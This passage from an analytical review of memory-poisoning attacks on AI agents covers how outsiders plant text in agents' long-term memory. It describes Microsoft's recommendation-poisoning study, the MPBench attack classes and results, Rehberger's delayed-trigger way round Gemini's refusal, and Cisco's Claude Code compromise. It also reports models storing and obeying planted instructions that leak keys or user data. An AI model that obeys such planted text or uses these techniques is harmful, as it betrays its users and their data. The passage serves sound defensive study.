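Criminals already use packages and configuration files in this way. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that added commands to seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and the code editor Cursor. The commands start the worm's malware, and some run when a developer opens a folder.

### The model's own output and stored memory

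When the office assistant summarises a supplier's email, the assistant chose the words but the supplier provided the facts. A cautious designer would therefore count everyone who could have written any part of the context window as a possible writer of the output. For an output y produced from texts x₁ to xₙ:

writers(y) = {model} ∪ writers(x₁) ∪ … ∪ writers(xₙ)

The condition for a trust boundary then sets a limit on what the output may do without a check. It may cause only those things that every possible writer has the right to cause:

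allowed(y) = ⋂ may(p), over every p in writers(y)

This rule is safe but restrictive. One stranger's email in the context window would limit everything the assistant writes afterwards to what a stranger may do, so it could not even save the bookkeeper's preference for paying on Fridays. OpenClaw's labels follow a milder version, in which the assistant's writing is treated as suspect only until the user's next message.

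Many memory systems don't track where a memory's content came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests several prompts that turn conversations into memories. One, modelled on the memory framework Mem0, limits the source material to messages from the user and the assistant. Claims from an email or web page can still get in, because the assistant's summary of that content is an assistant message.

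When the assistant saves a memory and a later session reads it back, that doesn't narrow down who could have written it. Magpie's maintainers apply the same reasoning to files in general, so any program outside the agent's sandbox must treat a file as untrusted input if the agent can write to it.

### Microsoft's study of recommendation poisoning

In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of businesses that use pre-filled links to promote themselves, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A website or email offers a button marked "Summarize with AI", which opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. The user gets the summary and has little reason to read the rest of the prompt. Microsoft lists working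 link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

Microsoft's researchers found the cases by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing, and food and recipe sites. (The study's introduction gives slightly different figures, "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.) All the cases involved real businesses, including a security vendor, and none involved a criminal group. All 50 prompts were designed to have a lasting effect, and the most aggressive were designed to save complete marketing copy, with product features and selling points.

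The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for such buttons. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names another, AI Share URL Creator, which creates the links with a single click. The makers advertise both as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

A sentence stored to advertise the company can also give strangers a way to influence the assistant. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections and forums. If an assistant has saved a site as authoritative, it may also trust what strangers post there.

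The figure of 50 counts different wordings, not links, emails, clicks or affected users. The study shows that attempts occurred, but Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text, how often they later retrieved it or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier in Copilot no longer worked. The only successful write shown is a demonstration with a fictional website.

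Some of the missing numbers may be obtainable. Microsoft published search queries for its customers' security teams, including one that finds users who clicked such links. However, a count of clicks would not show what the assistants saved.

The buttons are mostly on websites, but the researchers counted links in email, so they would have missed any company whose links never appeared in an email they reviewed. The true number is probably higher than 31, though the study gives no way to estimate it. Microsoft's statement that the technique is "already widespread" fits the range of industries and the ready-made tools, but is too strong if it means that many assistants now hold such memories.

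Summaries have already exaggerated the result. For example, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, cites more than 50 companies instead of 50 prompts and reports the manipulation of memory as fact.

### How common attacks are outside the laboratory

Attempts at prompt injection are easy to find on the public web, but rare. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 web archive for known phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Site operators had written 80.6% of them, contributors such as job advertisers 17.6%, and commenters and other users 1.8%. Many operators were defending their sites. Across all their sources, the researchers counted about 4,000 prompts meant to protect content, 3,000 meant to expose AI visitors, and 1,500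 meant to manipulate reputations.

Google searched the same archive and found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few prompts aimed at stealing data or deleting files were crude and often looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, and the starting point was evidently small. Forcepoint's own scan also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. It did find the same templates on several domains, which suggests somebody is distributing tools.

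These scans are poor evidence about memory because they searched for typical attack phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. A polite request to remember a company as a good source contains no such phrase, so the scans would probably have missed most of the prompts in Microsoft's sample.

Incident records also show few prompt injection attacks. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its latest list for language-model applications. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP drew on 7,714 incidents but gave them only about 25% of the weight, with practitioners' votes making up the other 75%. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard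 to stop injection, so that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, told IT Pro in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from researchers (*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). Proofpoint had reached a similar view of prompt injection in general a few months earlier. Its researchers suspect that criminals have little reason to switch to prompt injection while deceiving people still works so well. But they also found sellers on criminal forums offering tools that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, from about $150 a month.

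Kasabji's statement and Microsoft's findings are compatible because they concern different people. A legitimate business can profit from slightly biasing many customers' assistants, and it needs only a website plugin to do so. It also has to name itself in the prompt, so investigators can easily spot the practice. A thief who plants false bank details has good reason to avoid both the name and the telltale wording.

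Two criminal cases from the autumn of 2026 resemble memory poisoning, though no investigator reported a false memory in either. The AGENTS.md file was used in an attack on a real customer. Its changes to Codex's settings would have lasted into later sessions, but Forever's software stopped the attack before it installed anything. In September, an attacker published malicious versions of MemOS, a memory system for AI agents, and of the plugin that connects it to OpenClaw. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, the plugin's malware ran when OpenClaw started and each time the agent recalled a memory. The attacker controlled code in the memory path and used it to steal passwords and keys.

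Kasabji also warns that a poisoned memory may leave no malware, stolen password or compromised account for a security team to find, so some cases have probably gone unnoticed. This makes any estimate of criminal use uncertain, but it is not evidence that the number of unnoticed cases is large.

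## How text gets written into memory

A sentence in an email affects only the current task unless the agent saves it. Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, the routes by which text in the context window reaches long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and in who or what decides the entry's content. The classification doesn't depend on where the text came from, so text from an email or a web page could enter memory through any of the four.

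| Write channel | What triggers the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads while it works | The model, which judges what fits the policy in its system prompt |
| Summarisation | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model |
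| Task turned into a procedure | A finished task that looks worth repeating | The model, which judges what to keep |

The first channel is a direct write, because the instruction already contains the words to store. The other three are inferred writes, in which the model selects or composes the entry. Dash and colleagues give each channel a decision function, φ: C → {0, 1}, where C is the set of possible contexts, as in the definition of W. The function returns 1 if the write should go ahead. Because its input is the context, a stranger's words in the context window can influence the decision in every channel.

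### Explicit instructions and standing policies

If a bookkeeper asks an AI office assistant to remember that payments go out on Fridays, the assistant saves a note. The same request in a supplier's email can also make the assistant save a note if the model treats it as an instruction. The supplier only needs to know that the assistant responds to ordinary language.

An assistant's reply is poor evidence of what the assistant has stored. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for Hermes's memory, only a call to the memory tool changes the memory file, and small models often confirm a save without making that call.

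A model with a standing policy on what to save can write to memory without a specific request. The version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined gave the model a general instruction to save relevant or important information. Hermes saves preferences, corrections, project conventions and completed work unprompted. After a turn, it may also run a background review of the conversation and save more. By default, the user sees only a short notice that memory has changed.

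An attacker can get text into memory just by making it look worth keeping. If an email announces a change to a supplier's bank details, an assistant asked to summarise the inbox may save the new details for next month's payment.

The model's selectivity stops some attacks, but attackers can prepare for it. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many memory systems extract the notable parts of a conversation and reword them before storage. Earlier attacks often failed at this stage because the system dropped part of the planted text or split it between entries. Wang and colleagues tied the false content to a trigger phrase in a single statement so that the system would store them together. They also made the phrase resemble a name, because rewording tends to leave names unchanged. Their success rates reached 0.95.

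### Summaries and procedures

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, many agents compact it by replacing the older part with a summary. Some also write to long-term memory at this point. Before compacting, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save important context to its notes. The messages in that turn do not appear in the later conversation, so the user has little chance to notice a bad entry.

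A summary can easily lose the source of a claim. "The printing company's email says its account has changed" may become "the printing company's account has changed", which removes the reason to doubt the claim in a later session. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls this the destruction of provenance. It distinguishes a forged rule that survives compaction from a genuine safety rule that is lost in the process.

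Compaction can cause problems without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites an OpenAI report of a summary that turned the assistant's own plan into an unauthorised action in another task.

The fourth channel turns a finished task into a skill, a reusable set of instructions. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes usually does this after working out a multi-step job worth repeating, finding a way past errors, or receiving a correction from the user. Suppose the office assistant processes an invoice by following a supplier's guide that includes visiting the supplier's website to "confirm" the firm's login. If the assistant saves the whole sequence as its invoice procedure, it may repeat that visit for every supplier.

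This channel differs from the standing policy in what triggers a write. Under a standing policy, the agent judges content it has read, while here it judges the structure of the work it has just done. If the user asks the agent to save a procedure, the write belongs to the first channel because the user's instruction triggered it.

### The nine vulnerabilities

Dash and colleagues attribute the exposure of these channels to nine vulnerabilities in the model, the prompts and the architecture of the surrounding software.

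| Level | Vulnerability | Channels it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It reads instructions and data as one sequence | Explicit instruction |
| Model | It cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing policy, summarisation |
| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The summarising prompt does not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Summarisation |
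| Architecture | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the store | All except procedures |
| Architecture | Text from every source shares one context window | All except procedures |
| Architecture | Outsiders can bring on compaction by supplying long text | Summarisation |
| Architecture | Nothing inspects a new skill | Procedures |
| Architecture | The agent refines its skills and so reinforces a planted step | Procedures |

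The first vulnerability underlies the inseparability theorem, and rewording a prompt cannot remove it. The two prompt vulnerabilities are easier to reduce because a developer can specify exactly what the agent may save. The model would still have to apply those rules, so stating them precisely lowers the risk but does not add a check that can refuse a write.

How exposed Hermes is to the architectural vulnerabilities depends on its version and settings. Its current documentation describes a scan that blocks memory entries containing invisible characters or patterns typical of prompt injection and credential theft. The scan would not catch a note with a false account number, which contains none of these patterns. Hermes can also hold every memory write until the user approves it, and it has a separate approval setting for skills. Both settings are off by default.

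The last vulnerability could make a poisoned skill worse with use. Dash and colleagues argue that Hermes treats each run without an error as confirmation, so later revisions build on the planted step and other steps may come to depend on it. This mechanism is plausible, but their experiment did not test it because it measured only one follow-up session.

### MPBench and its six attack classes

Memory poisoning does harm only if the agent stores the attacker's content, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the content. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the stored content returns to the context window, and the action rate is the share of later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

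Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure the start and the end of this chain. It has 2,997 harmless cases and 3,240 attack cases, which cover seven areas of work, including email, files, calendars and web browsing. The attacker is an outsider who can plant text in material the agent reads but cannot access the memory store, alter the system prompt or send messages as the user.

The cases fall into six classes:

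- Explicit command: a document tells the agent to remember something.
- Conditional command: a document tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes".
- Repetition: a document makes the same claim at least three times in different words, so that a summary will treat it as important.
- Plausible false fact: a document states a falsehood as ordinary information, with no request to save it.
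- False precedent: a document describes an invented past task that succeeded by taking a step the attacker wants.
- Skill insertion: the agent performs a task that includes the attacker's step and saves the whole sequence as a skill.

The first five classes have 600 cases each, and the sixth has 240. Dash and colleagues call the first three classes strong-signal attacks because the text contains recognisable commands or patterns. They call the other three weak-signal attacks.

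In each test, the agent carries out a task that exposes it to the planted text. A separate judging model then searches the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the agent receives a question related to the poisoned entry, and the judging model decides whether the response reflects the instruction. Dash and colleagues checked a random sample of these judgments by hand and found that they agreed with human judgments.

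The attacks were run on OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences between them come from the surrounding software. OpenClaw did not support skill creation, so it was tested against only five classes of attack.

In the next table, "influence" is the share of successful writes that affected the follow-up session. Dash and colleagues call this the retrieval success rate, but it counts behaviour, so it is an action rate conditional on a successful write. The "both" columns show the product of the write success rate and influence.

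| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: influence | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: write | Hermes: influence | Hermes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
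| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Skill insertion | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average of the classes | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

Out of 100 documents that explicitly tell an OpenClaw agent to remember something, about 18 would produce a stored entry and about 8 would affect the follow-up session (0.1825 × 0.4423 ≈ 0.081). On Hermes, about 43 would produce a stored entry and about 37 would affect the follow-up session (0.4267 × 0.8633 ≈ 0.368).

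These figures apply to sessions that raise the poisoned topic, because each follow-up question was written to match its entry. A false note about a supplier's bank details would affect fewer payments if the bookkeeper seldom paid that supplier.

Explicit commands, the crudest attack, had the lowest write rate of all six classes on Hermes, below even plausible false facts. On OpenClaw they did worse than false precedents, although strong-signal attacks did better on average. This may be because the model recognised a bare command in outside material as suspicious, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

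### Why Hermes was easier to poison

Dash and colleagues point to two design choices in Hermes, which writes to memory more readily and automatically loads what it has written. Two rows of the table separate the effects of these choices fairly well.

An agent's write policy affects how often it stores plausible false facts. These facts contain no command, so the agent saves them only if it judges them worth keeping. Hermes, whose policy is to save whatever may be useful, stored 64.50% of them, while the more conservative OpenClaw stored 8.33%.

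The two agents stored conditional commands at similar rates, 67.89% on OpenClaw and 76.00% on Hermes, but the stored entries influenced 13.79% of follow-up sessions on OpenClaw and 92.76% on Hermes. Hermes loads its memory automatically, so a poisoned entry is in the context window before the user types anything. If OpenClaw waits for the model to search its memory, as Dash and colleagues describe, the model may answer without retrieving the entry.

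Across the five classes that both agents faced, Hermes's average write rate was about twice OpenClaw's, and its average influence after a write was nearly four times as high. By this measure, influence after a write contributed more to the gap between the agents than the write policy did.

According to Nous Research's documentation, Hermes's main memory file can hold at most 2,200 characters. If a new entry would exceed that limit, the memory tool returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove older entries before retrying. Dash and colleagues incorrectly describe 2,200 characters as the threshold at which Hermes compacts its memory, and they suggest that attackers can reach it easily. An attacker could still exploit the small file, since each planted entry takes space from genuine ones, but this is a different mechanism from summarizing the conversation.

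The explanation of OpenClaw's low influence is less certain, because OpenClaw's documentation says the agent loads recent notes automatically. OpenClaw's *Memory* page already described this behaviour when a user reposted it in March 2026. If the tested version worked this way, recent poisoned notes could have been in the context window without a search, and there would have to be another reason the model so often ignored them.

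Later experiments also found much more influence on OpenClaw. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested stored rules that told the agent to leak private information during an ordinary office task. On OpenClaw, the rules worked in an average of 55.5% of later sessions, ranging from 30.8% to 75.8% across three models. These results don't contradict those from MPBench, which used different attacks and models, but they show that OpenClaw's design did not by itself keep influence near 17%.

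Automatic loading is a good explanation for the gap, but nobody has measured its effect. A cleaner test would run Hermes with and without automatic loading and keep everything else the same.

The MPBench figures describe an older version of OpenClaw. The current version leaves memory files out of the automatic context if it has recorded them as untrusted. It also consolidates notes in the background by default, which the documentation from about May 2026 described as optional (OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory*).

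Dash and colleagues conclude that the same choices that make memory useful for long tasks also make it easier to poison. MPBench supports the claim about poisoning, but it did not measure how much useful information each agent remembered. Developers therefore can't use it to estimate how much usefulness they would lose with a stricter write policy.

### What the detectors caught

One defence is to scan incoming text for attacks before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors as supplied on poisoning attempts, then tested three of them after retraining or adaptation to memory poisoning.

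| Detector | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

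PromptArmor did best as supplied, helped by a far larger model than the other detectors use (70 billion parameters, compared with 86 million for PIGuard). Its detection rate still fell from 84.44% on strong-signal attacks to 42.50% on weak-signal ones, such as plausible false facts.

The percentages fit a sample of about 300 attacks, with 60 from each of the five classes that both agents faced. If that is the sample, the weak-signal figures cover only 120 cases of plausible false facts and false precedents, and leave out skill insertion. A difference of a few points between detectors would then mean little.

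The false alarm rate matters because most incoming text is harmless. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 emails and 10 of them contain a plausible false fact. At PromptArmor's rates, the detector would catch about 4 of the 10 and flag about 100 harmless emails. CommandSans, as supplied, would flag about 4,500.

#### Why a false fact is hard to detect

Consider the sentence "Our bank details have changed; please use the new account from 1 July." A genuine supplier might send it, and so might a fraudster. An input filter sees the same words in both cases and must give the same answer. If honest senders and attackers produced exactly the same texts with the same frequencies, then for any filter that sees only the text,

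P(flag | attack) = P(flag | honest)

If false supplier notices read the same as genuine ones, a filter that caught 90% of the false notices would also block 90% of the genuine ones. A command to save something is easier to filter, because suppliers' emails rarely mention the assistant's memory. To tell whether a notice is true, somebody has to check beyond its text, for example by phoning the supplier on a known number.

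Retraining raised PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%, while its false alarms rose only to 5.33%. The planted false facts therefore did contain some detectable trace, and Dash and colleagues' conclusion that retraining brought no meaningful improvement is too strong for this group of attacks. But the trace may be specific to the benchmark, because a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote the attack cases from templates, and a detector can learn a template's patterns. It would have less to learn from if a fraudster copied the wording of a real supplier's notice.

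OpenClaw's maintainers also consider scans of memory content unreliable for catching poisoned facts, so they rely on records of origin instead. Dash and colleagues likewise recommend moving the defence from the input to the write path, where software can check whether the agent is authorised to store such an entry.

### One model and labelled text

Dash and colleagues name two main limits of their study. The first is that it used only one model. Results from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, suggest that this matters a great deal. They sent OpenClaw emails with a plain request to save a false memory and let the agent process the inbox in the background. The write rate depended almost entirely on the model:

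| Model | Write rate for the plain request |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 8.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.5% |

The first two models were vulnerable despite their zeros. When Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to write more persuasive emails, the write rate rose to 96.4% with GPT-5.4 and 73.2% with Sonnet 4.6. A low rate under a crude attack is therefore weak evidence of safety against a skilled one, and MPBench's template-written attacks may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, and their rates could differ.

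With GPT-5.4, the persuasive emails also changed the agent's later behaviour in 87.5% of all attempts, compared with the 8% end-to-end rate for explicit commands on the same agent in MPBench.

The second limit is how the planted text reached the agent. For email, Slack messages and web pages, the researchers put the text beside the user's request in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data. In ordinary use, the agent would fetch the text with a tool and might receive no such warning.

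This simplification could bias the write rates in either direction. The warning probably lowers them, since it marks the text as coming from outside. But the set-up could also raise them, because the planted text always reaches the context window, while a real agent might never open the email.

Huang and colleagues found that agents saved a rule to memory more often when the instruction to do so came in plain text than in a PDF or image. They put the same instructions into all three formats and tested them with three models. OpenClaw's average write rate was 99.4% for plain text, 67.2% for PDFs and 54.5% for images. Claude Code's averages were 91.4%, 61.9% and 47.5%, respectively. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text enters the task context directly, whereas a PDF or image needs a tool call, after which the agent is more likely to treat the content as untrusted.

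That explanation remains a guess, because software can also lose or garble a file's text when extracting it. Still, the results make it hard to accept Dash and colleagues' claim that the mode of delivery does not affect the agent's behaviour. Their 18.25% write rate for explicit commands on OpenClaw came partly from text with a warning attached, and an assistant that receives a pasted email without a warning could be much easier to poison.

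## Why stored text is trusted in later sessions

### Rehberger's demonstrations

In May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that strangers could also write to that memory. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes. A Google Doc that the user mentioned in a chat could add memories, one for each bullet point, and an uploaded image could also add them. Web pages were less reliable because ChatGPT read the planted page but at first refused to call its memory tool, and Rehberger got around the refusal only some of the time. ChatGPT's software added each saved entry to the end of the system prompt in every new conversation.

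OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue". Rehberger disagreed and in June sent a second demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page planted a standing instruction in memory, and the ChatGPT app for macOS then sent every later message and reply to an outside server. OpenAI fixed this in September 2024 by blocking the route that carried the data out, but websites and documents could still add memories.

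ChatGPT also began using a second model, SearchGPT, to browse the web. SearchGPT cannot read the user's memories, but the security company Tenable found a way around this separation and contacted OpenAI in December 2024. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an attacker could get SearchGPT to output instructions that ChatGPT then followed. A comment on a popular website could plant a memory if a user asked for a summary of the page.

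Google's Gemini had a different safeguard. It generally would not call sensitive tools while processing untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how Rehberger got past this by delaying the call. A document planted a condition in Gemini's summary so that an ordinary reply such as "yes" would trigger a save to memory. When the user replied, Gemini treated the save as the user's request and recorded that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. MPBench's conditional commands work the same way.

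Gemini shows a notice when it saves something and lists the entries on a page the user can check, so OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) overstates the corruption by describing it as permanent. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Techzine reports that Google had limited earlier attacks by restricting the links Gemini could display, but took no further steps against delayed triggers once it knew of no remaining way to extract data.

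OpenAI's 2024 repair had limited what a poisoned memory entry could do. By September 2025 OpenAI had also tried to keep outside text and memory apart. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a rule that stopped a chat from using memory after it had used a connector, such as the link to Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards, and that a shared file could still cause it to write to memory. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December 2025.

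### Cisco's compromise of Claude Code

In 2026 Cisco showed how one package install could change an agent's behaviour in every project on a computer. In Cisco's example, a user asks Claude Code to set up a repository, and Claude offers to install the packages the repository needs. If the user approves, a script in one of the packages runs with the user's permissions.

The script overwrites the memory file of every project. It also adds a hook, a command that runs before each prompt and inserts its output into the context window. Finally, it changes the user's command-line settings so that automatic memory turns back on each time Claude Code starts, even if the user had disabled it. The compromise survives a restart and affects projects unrelated to the repository.

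The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these memory files into the system prompt. Cisco's researchers planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key, a secret that gives software access to a service. Claude recommended putting it directly in a source file that the user would share with others, and gave no warning.

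Cisco took the first result as confirmation that Claude treated memory as a system-level instruction. The test doesn't establish this, because Claude would probably also follow a harmless formatting request in an ordinary user message. The advice about the key is better evidence, since it went against what a coding assistant would normally recommend.

Anthropic replied that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including scripts that run as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. OpenClaw makes a similar argument about its memory files. Anthropic still removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code v2.1.50. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a member of the Cisco team, calls this the right fix for the attack path the team had found, but raises the question of how many other tools still trust their memory by default.

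The fix changed where the text goes, but Claude Code still writes and loads memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that Claude Code loads the notes Claude writes for itself at the start of every session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that users write, arrives as a user message immediately after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Give Claude context* (2026). That is a lower position than the system prompt, but the text is still presented as the user's. Anthropic's documentation describes the personal instruction files in the user's home directory as "files you wrote yourself", and Claude Code mostly trusts them on that basis, even though Cisco's script could have written to them as easily as the user could.

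### The argument in five premises

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. Text from an untrusted source can cause a write to long-term memory.
2. The write drops or blurs the text's origin.
3. Retrieval places the entry among the system's own knowledge or instructions.
4. The model gives text in that position weight.
5. By then, the user is no longer looking at the source.

Stored text can therefore have more authority in a later session than its source had when the text arrived. In the earlier notation, grants(r, x) grows between sessions while may(p) stays the same.

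The second and third premises are design choices, because a developer can store the source with each entry and decide where in the context window the entry goes. The first and fourth depend partly on the model's training and partly on the software around it. The fifth follows from the purpose of memory, which is to save the user from going back to the source, though software could still show that source when it matters.

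### Whether outside text causes a write

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the whole chain on six models. The attacker controls one document and cannot see or edit the memory store. The researchers created 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory they wanted the assistant to save. The false memory was meant to change how the assistant talks in 500 pairs, for example by inventing a preference, and how it uses its tools in the other 200.

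The attack wrapped each false memory in the same reusable instruction. To find that instruction, one model generated possible wordings and a second analyzed why the unsuccessful ones failed. An older attack, which hid the request in a fake user review, worked less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models when the models wrote the memories themselves.

To measure later behaviour, the researchers mixed planted memories with ordinary ones and started new sessions. They did this for every model, including those that would rarely have stored the planted memory themselves. The table shows write rates when the model decides what to save, and action rates in sessions on a related topic in which the memory was retrieved.

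| Model | Write rate: conversation | Write rate: tool use | Action rate after retrieval: conversation | Action rate after retrieval: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

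The first premise clearly holds for most of these models, but the write rate also depends on the software. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers ran it with the document format and memory tool of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant. Rates also fell, to between 13.6% and 86.4% for the conversation goals, when a separate program decided what to save. Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most of the tool-use attacks in more permissive setups, which suggests its training helped.

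Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on live products, and 24 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. Because they had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, the result shows that such attacks carry over to real products, but not how often a new one would work.

In early experiments for *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) could not reliably make Claude Code and Codex copy instructions from outside material into the agents' memory files. They suggest that the agents treat these files as more privileged. But they report no success rates, and Huang and colleagues' plain-text attacks on Claude Code usually worked. The two teams used different attacks, which may fully explain the different results.

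### What the entry loses and where it goes

In Pulipaka and colleagues' attacks, the attacker wants the system to store a statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink. The system saves a claim from a web page as something the user once said, without recording the page as the source, so in a later session the claim appears to come from the user.

Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, examined what happens with different kinds of memory. They built an email assistant and sent it one crafted email. The assistant reads the email while handling the inbox, and the attacker's text enters memory. Nothing happens until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, at which point the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. The researchers tried four kinds of memory, one at a time:

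- A list of notes that the assistant edits with a tool. The software adds the whole list to the system prompt.
- Mem0, in which a second model extracts facts from each turn. The software retrieves the ten facts closest to the user's message.
- A searchable archive of past conversations, cut into chunks. The software retrieves the eight closest chunks.
- The full conversation history, up to the size of the context window.

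Piet and colleagues say Mem0 keeps a history of where its entries came from, but the attack still worked 80% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5-mini. A record of origin offers no protection unless the system acts on it when retrieving the entry.

Stored text escapes many existing defences because they inspect or mark the output of tools, such as a web page that the agent has just fetched. A memory entry typically arrives through the system prompt instead, which companies train their models to trust.

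Their results support this explanation only in part. Of the four kinds of memory, only the list of notes went into the system prompt, yet on GPT-5-mini it had the lowest attack success rate, 15%, compared with 60–85% for the others. On Gemini, the list's 85% was in the middle of the range. The comparison is imperfect because the assistant had to choose to add something to the list, while the other three saved text automatically. Still, an entry can do harm from outside the system prompt, so moving entries out of it, as Anthropic did, is a limited remedy.

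### How much weight the model gives it

The last two columns of the earlier table are the most direct evidence for the fourth premise. Once a planted memory about tool use was in the context window, the models did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of sessions on a related topic, compared with 6–17% on unrelated topics. Pulipaka and colleagues explain the gap by noting that the memories worked best when they resembled useful background to the task, such as a preference or a project requirement. The model could then act on the false memory while appearing to do what the user had asked.

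The range of 60–89% leaves out the earlier steps. Including them for Sonnet 4.6 and the tool-use goals:

0.065 (written) × 0.94 (retrieved, if written) × 0.60 (acted on, if retrieved) ≈ 0.037

About 4 in 100 such documents would therefore lead Sonnet 4.6 to act in one related session. Across all six models, Pulipaka and colleagues reported end-to-end rates of 3.0–66.0% for tool use and 41.0–73.9% for conversation, but at most 5% for unrelated topics.

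Gadgil and colleagues skipped the write step and placed malicious rules directly in the files of an invented software engineer. The first rule was to include code in every new program that would print the user's private login key. The second was to use an old version of a software package with known security flaws, and the third was to recommend a particular credit card. They tested each model ten times per rule.

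| Model | Prints the private key | Installs the flawed package | Recommends the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Claude Code) | 80% | 100% | 10% |
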